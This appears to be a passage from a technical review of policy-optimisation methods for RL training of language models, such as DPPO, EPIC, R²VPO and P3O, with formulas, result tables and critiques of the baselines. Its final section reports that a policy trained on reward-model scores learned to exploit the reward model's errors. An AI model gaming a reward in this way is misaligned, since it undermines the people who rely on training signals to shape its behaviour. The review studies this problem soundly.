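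Zhang and colleagues compared their method with PPO at several fixed clip ranges, an appropriate control for width. From at least three runs per task, they report faster learning or better performance on the more complex robot tasks and similar results on simple ones such as Swimmer, but they present these results only as learning curves. The evaluation episodes don't count towards their algorithm's budget of a million steps, so it learns from experience that the fixed-range versions of PPO don't get.

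## Trials of limits set from measured policy change

APMPO and GAPO use rewards to set limits on how far the policy may move. Another group of methods measures how far the policy has already moved and does not use the spread of rewards. These methods have kept training stable in several runs where ordinary clipping failed, mostly when the data came from an older policy or a different program. Few of the trials compared them with a clip range tuned for the same conditions, and none of the methods detects errors in the rewards.

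### A separate range for each action

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, proposed an early version, TRGPPO. It keeps PPO's clipped objective but derives a separate range for each action from a KL limit δ. The upper end is the largest probability ratio that any policy within the limit could give that action, and the lower end is the smallest. For an action with old probability p, the two ends are the values of r that solve

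p log(1/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − pr)) = δ.

The table uses δ = 0.0204, the KL that a clip range of 0.2 allows when p is one half.

| Old probability | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.06 |

TRGPPO widens the clip range for unlikely actions but never makes it narrower than PPO's. A likely action, such as one with a probability of 0.9, would still get PPO's range of 0.8 to 1.2.

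Wang and colleagues designed TRGPPO to stop PPO from settling on mediocre actions. In their example, three actions earn 1, 0.5 and −50, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. PPO samples one action per round, changes its probability by 20% and spreads the difference evenly over the other two. In the first round, it has a 60% chance of sampling the mediocre action, which lowers the best action's probability by 0.06. On average, the best action's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.176 in that round. In simulations with random starting policies, PPO got stuck in about 30% of runs, while TRGPPO found the best action in almost all of them.

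Wang and colleagues also compared TRGPPO with PPO on six simulated-robot tasks, using ten seeds each. TRGPPO's average return late in training was higher on five tasks, by 2% (Swimmer) to 19% (Walker2d), and lower on Reacher. On four tasks, TRGPPO reached a set score with about 40% less data. Its KL divergence stayed similar to PPO's, whereas PPO with a clip range of 0.6 for every action failed on most tasks. The main PPO baseline used the recommended range of 0.2 without tuning. Most of TRGPPO's ranges were much wider, so a fixed range of 0.3 or 0.4 would have been a useful control.

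### Masking by the amount of probability moved

DPPO, the method of Qi and colleagues, measures the distance between policies by estimated divergence instead of the probability ratio. It removes a sampled token's gradient only if the update would push the token's probability ratio further from 1 and the estimated TV or KL divergence between the policy that generated the data and the current one exceeds a threshold. Updates that bring the ratio back towards 1 always keep their gradient, as in PPO.

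Calculating the divergence over the whole vocabulary would take too much memory, so DPPO uses one of two approximations. The binary version treats all tokens except the sampled one as a single alternative, so its TV estimate is the change in the sampled token's probability. The top-K version tracks the 20 most likely tokens and the sampled one, and combines the rest.

Both approximations can underestimate the divergence but never overestimate it. Suppose the sampled token stays at 0.3 while two others swap probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. The true TV is 0.5, but the binary estimate is zero. The top-K version would catch this change. In one of Qi and colleagues' runs, the top 20 tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps. The binary and top-K versions still performed about equally well in training. Cai and colleagues also tried top-K estimates and found that they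 used too much memory and made the threshold very hard to tune.

The threshold determines whether DPPO is stricter than clipping on common tokens. Qi and colleagues set the TV threshold to 0.2 in most of their large runs. With a lower clip range of 0.2, GRPO removes the gradient when a token loses a fifth of its probability, and that drop is always less than 0.2. GRPO would therefore have blocked nearly every update that this version of DPPO blocks, along with many others. Qi and colleagues give a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 as an example of a dangerous update that PPO allows, but this version of DPPO also allows it, because the change is only 0.19. The KL version, with a threshold of 0.05, blocks that fall and is stricter than the lower clip for tokens with a probability above about 0.75. Since both versions did well, most of the benefit probably comes from loosening the limit on rare tokens.

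Qi and colleagues trained models on about 13,000 mathematics problems in five settings. Four used versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and one used the smaller Qwen3-8B-Base. They compared DPPO with GRPO, with a lower clip range of 0.2 and an upper one of 0.27, and with CISPO, which caps large ratios but never removes a gradient. DPPO learned faster than GRPO and ended with better scores on the AIME competition problems in all five settings, though the paper shows these scores only as learning curves. GRPO collapsed in one setting and CISPO in another, while DPPO stayed stable in all five. DPPO also reached a nearly perfect score in the earlier test on 1,460 solvable problems.

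One of the five settings used router replay, which records the subnetworks that processed each token during generation and reuses them in training. This removes one source of mismatch between the generation and training programs. DPPO without router replay still beat the baselines that used it.

Qi and colleagues partly tuned the GRPO baseline on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base by trying several upper clip ranges, and they tried three thresholds for each version of DPPO. Every DPPO setting beat every GRPO setting, and DPPO's results varied less. They kept the lower clip range at 0.2, however, and loosening only the upper limit had helped little in their earlier experiment on rare tokens. Their sweep may therefore have missed GRPO's best setting.

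Qi and colleagues also list the tokens that GRPO clips most often. These include numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which the researchers take as a sign that clipping interferes with reasoning. But the lists also include "the" and commas. It is hard to tell whether clipping affects reasoning words disproportionately without knowing how often each token appears overall.

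Cai and colleagues separate the choice of divergence from the choice of how to estimate it. In this framework, PPO corresponds to TV estimated from the ratio of one sampled token. Their preferred alternative multiplies the token's contribution to the divergence by its old probability, so a large ratio on a rare token has little effect. With TV, the result is half the change in the token's probability, and limiting this quantity is equivalent to DPPO's binary rule with a rescaled threshold. Their best combination used KL instead of TV and raised average scores over standard GRPO by up to 50% on mathematics and 14% on coding.

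### Limiting the ratio of the whole prefix

DPPO checks each token separately, but small changes to many tokens can add up to a large change in the policy's output. EPIC, from Li and colleagues, limits this cumulative change. Its prefix ratio is the product of the token ratios from the start of the response to the current token. Weighting each token's exact advantage by the prefix ratio gives the true change in return, because the ratio accounts for both how often the new policy reaches that point and what it does there. In the two-token example, when p rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the ordinary surrogate predicts a score of 0.44, while the prefix-weighted version gives the correct 0.42.

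For each token, EPIC then does the following:

1. It calculates the prefix ratio r and the geometric mean of the old probabilities of the tokens so far.
2. It finds the two values of r at which r − 1 − log r equals tδ divided by that mean, where t is the number of tokens so far. The average of r − 1 − log r under the old policy is the KL divergence between the old and new distributions of prefixes.
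3. It takes the t-th root of the prefix ratio and of both limits, so that they are on a per-token scale.
4. It clips the rescaled ratio at these limits, and uses it to weight the gradient of the current token only.

Li and colleagues set δ to 0.002 for the upper limit and 0.0005 for the lower one. The table shows the upper limit when the old probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.8. The last column shows how much more likely a response of the same length can become under GSPO, using the upper range of 0.0004 from the same experiments.

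| Tokens so far | EPIC, whole prefix | EPIC, per token | GSPO, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.0004 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.006 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 1.002 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 29 | 1.0003 | 55 |

EPIC's per-token limit tightens as the response gets longer, so the permitted change in the whole response grows much more slowly than under GSPO.

The paper's proof that EPIC's penalised objective guarantees improvement is almost immediate. With exact advantages, the prefix-weighted objective already equals the true change in return, so subtracting any penalty gives a lower bound. The practical algorithm uses one estimated advantage for the whole response and the t-th root of the prefix ratio, so the equality no longer holds.

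Li and colleagues tested EPIC on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with about 18,000 mathematics problems. Each batch provided eight gradient steps, so the later steps used data from a policy that was several updates old. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on four competition benchmarks over three seeds.

| Method | What it clips | Lower and upper settings | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
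| GRPO | Token ratio | 0.2, 0.2 | 28.7 |
| GSPO | Geometric mean over the response | 0.0003, 0.0004 | 32.8 |
| RIPO | Token ratio, with a range that depends on the token's probability | 0.05, 0.05 | 33.0 |
| CTPO | Prefix ratio, with a range that depends on position | 0.025, 0.05 | 34.0 |
| DAPO | Token ratio | 0.2, 0.28 | 35.5 |
| EPIC | Prefix ratio, with a KL limit | 0.0005, 0.002 | 39.3 |

EPIC scored 6.5 points more than GSPO and beat it on all four benchmarks. It scored 3.9 points more than DAPO, the strongest baseline. CTPO also clips the prefix ratio but scored lower than DAPO, so clipping the prefix ratio isn't enough by itself.

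The baselines used their published clip ranges, which their developers didn't choose for this model with eight steps per batch. In a separate comparison, GRPO with an upper range of 0.28 scored 34.0, over five points more than the table's score for GRPO with 0.2. A small change in the clip range may therefore change the score by almost as much as EPIC's lead over GSPO. Li and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint by its average on the same four benchmarks, which raises every method's score and favours runs that fluctuate more.

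The separate comparison also tested GRPO with two forms of router replay, which scored 36.8 and 36.4. EPIC scored 38.1 without router replay. EPIC's training was also stable. Late in training, its gap between the generating and training programs was among the smallest of the methods compared, and its outputs kept more variety than those of GRPO and RIPO.

The standard version divides the limit by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. When Li and colleagues divided by the full probability of the prefix instead, which becomes tiny after a few dozen tokens, the limit became so loose that almost all clipping happened near the start of the response. This version scored 27% on AIME 2024, compared with 33% for the standard version.

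### Ratio variance and effective sample size

Two other methods summarise policy change over a whole batch. One uses the variance of the probability ratios, and the other uses the effective sample size, which is

(average ratio)² / average squared ratio.

Multiplying by the number of samples gives roughly how many equally weighted samples the batch is worth. The table shows three batches of four samples.

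| Probability ratios | Ratio variance | Effective sample size | Equivalent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 1 |

When the ratios average 1, the effective sample size is 1/(1 + ratio variance), so either number can be computed from the other. Neither depends on the rewards. In every row, the reward variance is 0.25 if two of the four samples earn 1 and the others earn 0, and zero if all four earn 1.

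Luo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization*, replace the clip with a penalty on ratio variance. Their method, R²VPO, maximises the average of

r × A − λ(r − 1)².

For small updates, half the ratio variance approximates the KL divergence in either direction, so penalizing the ratio variance is close to penalizing KL. The gradient shrinks smoothly as the ratio moves away from 1 and reaches zero at r = 1 + A/(2λ). The ratio of a token with twice the advantage can therefore move twice as far from 1, as it does in the exponential-weight solution when updates are small.

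The coefficient λ can be fixed, or it can adapt to keep the ratio variance near a constant target, much like the coefficient in PPO's adaptive KL penalty. The suggested fixed value, 0.04, sets a very loose limit. With an advantage of 1, the gradient would reach zero only at a ratio of 13.5. Matching a clip range of 0.2 would require a λ of 2.5. In an adaptive run on Qwen3-8B, λ stayed near zero early on and then rose gradually. Luo and colleagues conclude that strict clipping early in training is unnecessary. However, the learning rate was only 10⁻⁶, which may by itself have kept early updates small.

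Luo and colleagues trained seven language models on mathematics problems and averaged their scores over five benchmarks.

| Method | Average score over seven models |
|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4 |
| GRPO | 42.5 |
| GRPO with a wider upper range | 44.9 |
| R²VPO, fresh data only | 44.9 |
| R²VPO, reusing older data | 46.3 |

With fresh data, R²VPO did no better on average than GRPO with a wider upper clip range, and it scored lower on four of the seven models. So replacing the clip with a variance penalty brought little benefit by itself. R²VPO did better when it also reused data from earlier rounds, getting the best score on five of the seven models. In a test on Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO's performance dropped sharply as the stored data got older, while R²VPO's held up. The main comparison includes only two clip settings for GRPO.

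Luo and colleagues also compared R²VPO with PPO on ten simulated-robot tasks, using five seeds and a fixed λ. PPO learned almost nothing on a task where a robot must catch a ball in a cup, which R²VPO solved. On a running task, PPO's performance collapsed late in training, while R²VPO's kept improving.

Ratio variance and DPPO's TV estimate can differ greatly on the relative size of the same updates. In Qi and colleagues' two examples, a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, and a common token's falls from 0.99 to 0.80. If the other tokens change in proportion, the ratio variance is 0.98 for the first change and 3.6 for the second. The second change is therefore less than four times as large as the first by ratio variance, but about 19 times as large by TV. A limit on ratio variance or effective sample size thus still puts much more weight on rare tokens than a limit on TV does.

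### Letting effective sample size set the limit

Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, replace the clip range with limits based on effective sample size. They adapted P3O, a 2019 algorithm for games and simulated robots, to language models. P3O calculates each token's probability ratio r using the probability recorded by the program that generated the token, then computes the effective sample size e over the batch. Each token's gradient is weighted by the smaller of r and e, and a KL penalty with coefficient 1 − e pulls the policy back towards the one that generated the data.

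In the second batch above, e is 0.57. The first three samples keep their weights of 0.5, and the fourth gets 0.57 instead of 2.5. The penalty coefficient is 0.43. If all four advantages were positive, PPO with a clip range of 0.2 would remove the fourth sample's gradient. P3O never removes a sample's gradient, so it relies on the penalty to stop the policy from moving too far.

Fakoor and colleagues compared one P3O run with GRPO at three clip ranges on two models. Training took only one gradient step per batch, so the ratios differed from 1 only because the generating and training programs computed different probabilities for the same text. The table shows the average reward over the last five steps.

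| Model | GRPO, 0.2 | GRPO, 0.4 | GRPO, 0.6 | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 0.196 | 0.467 | 0.514 | 0.510 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.241 | 0.268 | 0.263 | 0.263 |

P3O came close to the best fixed range on both models without a search. On the first model, the widest fixed range tested did best, so an even wider one might have done better. In another test on Qwen3-4B-Base, P3O scored between the best and worst GRPO settings on every benchmark. The work also appears as *Trust the Batch, Online or Offline*, which claims in its abstract that the method matches or exceeds tuned baselines. These results are better evidence that it matches them than that it exceeds them.

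Scores on new problems are harder to interpret. When responses could run to 16,384 tokens, GRPO with a clip range of 0.6 beat P3O on all five benchmarks, but every model from the clip sweep did worse than before training. Training had limited responses to 1,024 tokens.

P3O's clearest success came when Qwen3-8B-Base generated responses with 8-bit numbers and trained with 16-bit ones, which increases the mismatch between the generation and training programs. P3O and GRPO both peaked at step 16 with a reward of about 0.55. GRPO collapsed to below 0.1 by step 27, while P3O stayed above 0.49 until step 35. GRPO used a clip range of 0.4 and no correction for the mismatch, and Fakoor and colleagues didn't test other clip ranges under these conditions. Each setting had only one run, so the timing of the collapse could partly be chance.

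Measuring policy change helps only if the measurement includes every difference between the policies. Fakoor and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how often unlikely tokens are sampled. The recorded probabilities didn't include this change, so neither did the effective sample size. At a temperature of 0.6, both GRPO and P3O collapsed on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. At 1.2, only GRPO collapsed, so P3O's stability in that run must have had another cause.

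### Errors in the rewards

Most of these methods replace one constant with another. DPPO has a divergence threshold, EPIC has two values of δ, and R²VPO has a fixed λ or a variance target. P3O has no such constant, but its formula depends only on probability ratios. Two batches with the same ratios have the same effective sample size, so P3O would apply the same cap and penalty coefficient to both, even if a broken checker gave out rewards at random. R²VPO could worsen the effect of bad rewards, because overestimating a token's advantage also increases how far its probability can move.

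Qi and colleagues observed a related problem when they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on scores from a reward model. After 150 steps, DPPO scored 51 and GRPO scored 37. On AlpacaEval, a separate test of open-ended answers, DPPO's length-adjusted win rate was 81%, compared with 77% for GRPO and 59% before training. By step 450, DPPO's reward-model score had risen to 70, but its later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval. The policy had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, even though DPPO limited every update. Many small steps in the wrong direction can add up to a large change, and a stricter limit would mainly have delayed it.

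Queeney and colleagues' uncertainty-aware TRPO uses a trust region that depends on both the KL divergence and the disagreement between samples' gradients, which reflects their rewards. But it would not have detected the reward model's errors either if they pushed most samples' gradients in the same direction.
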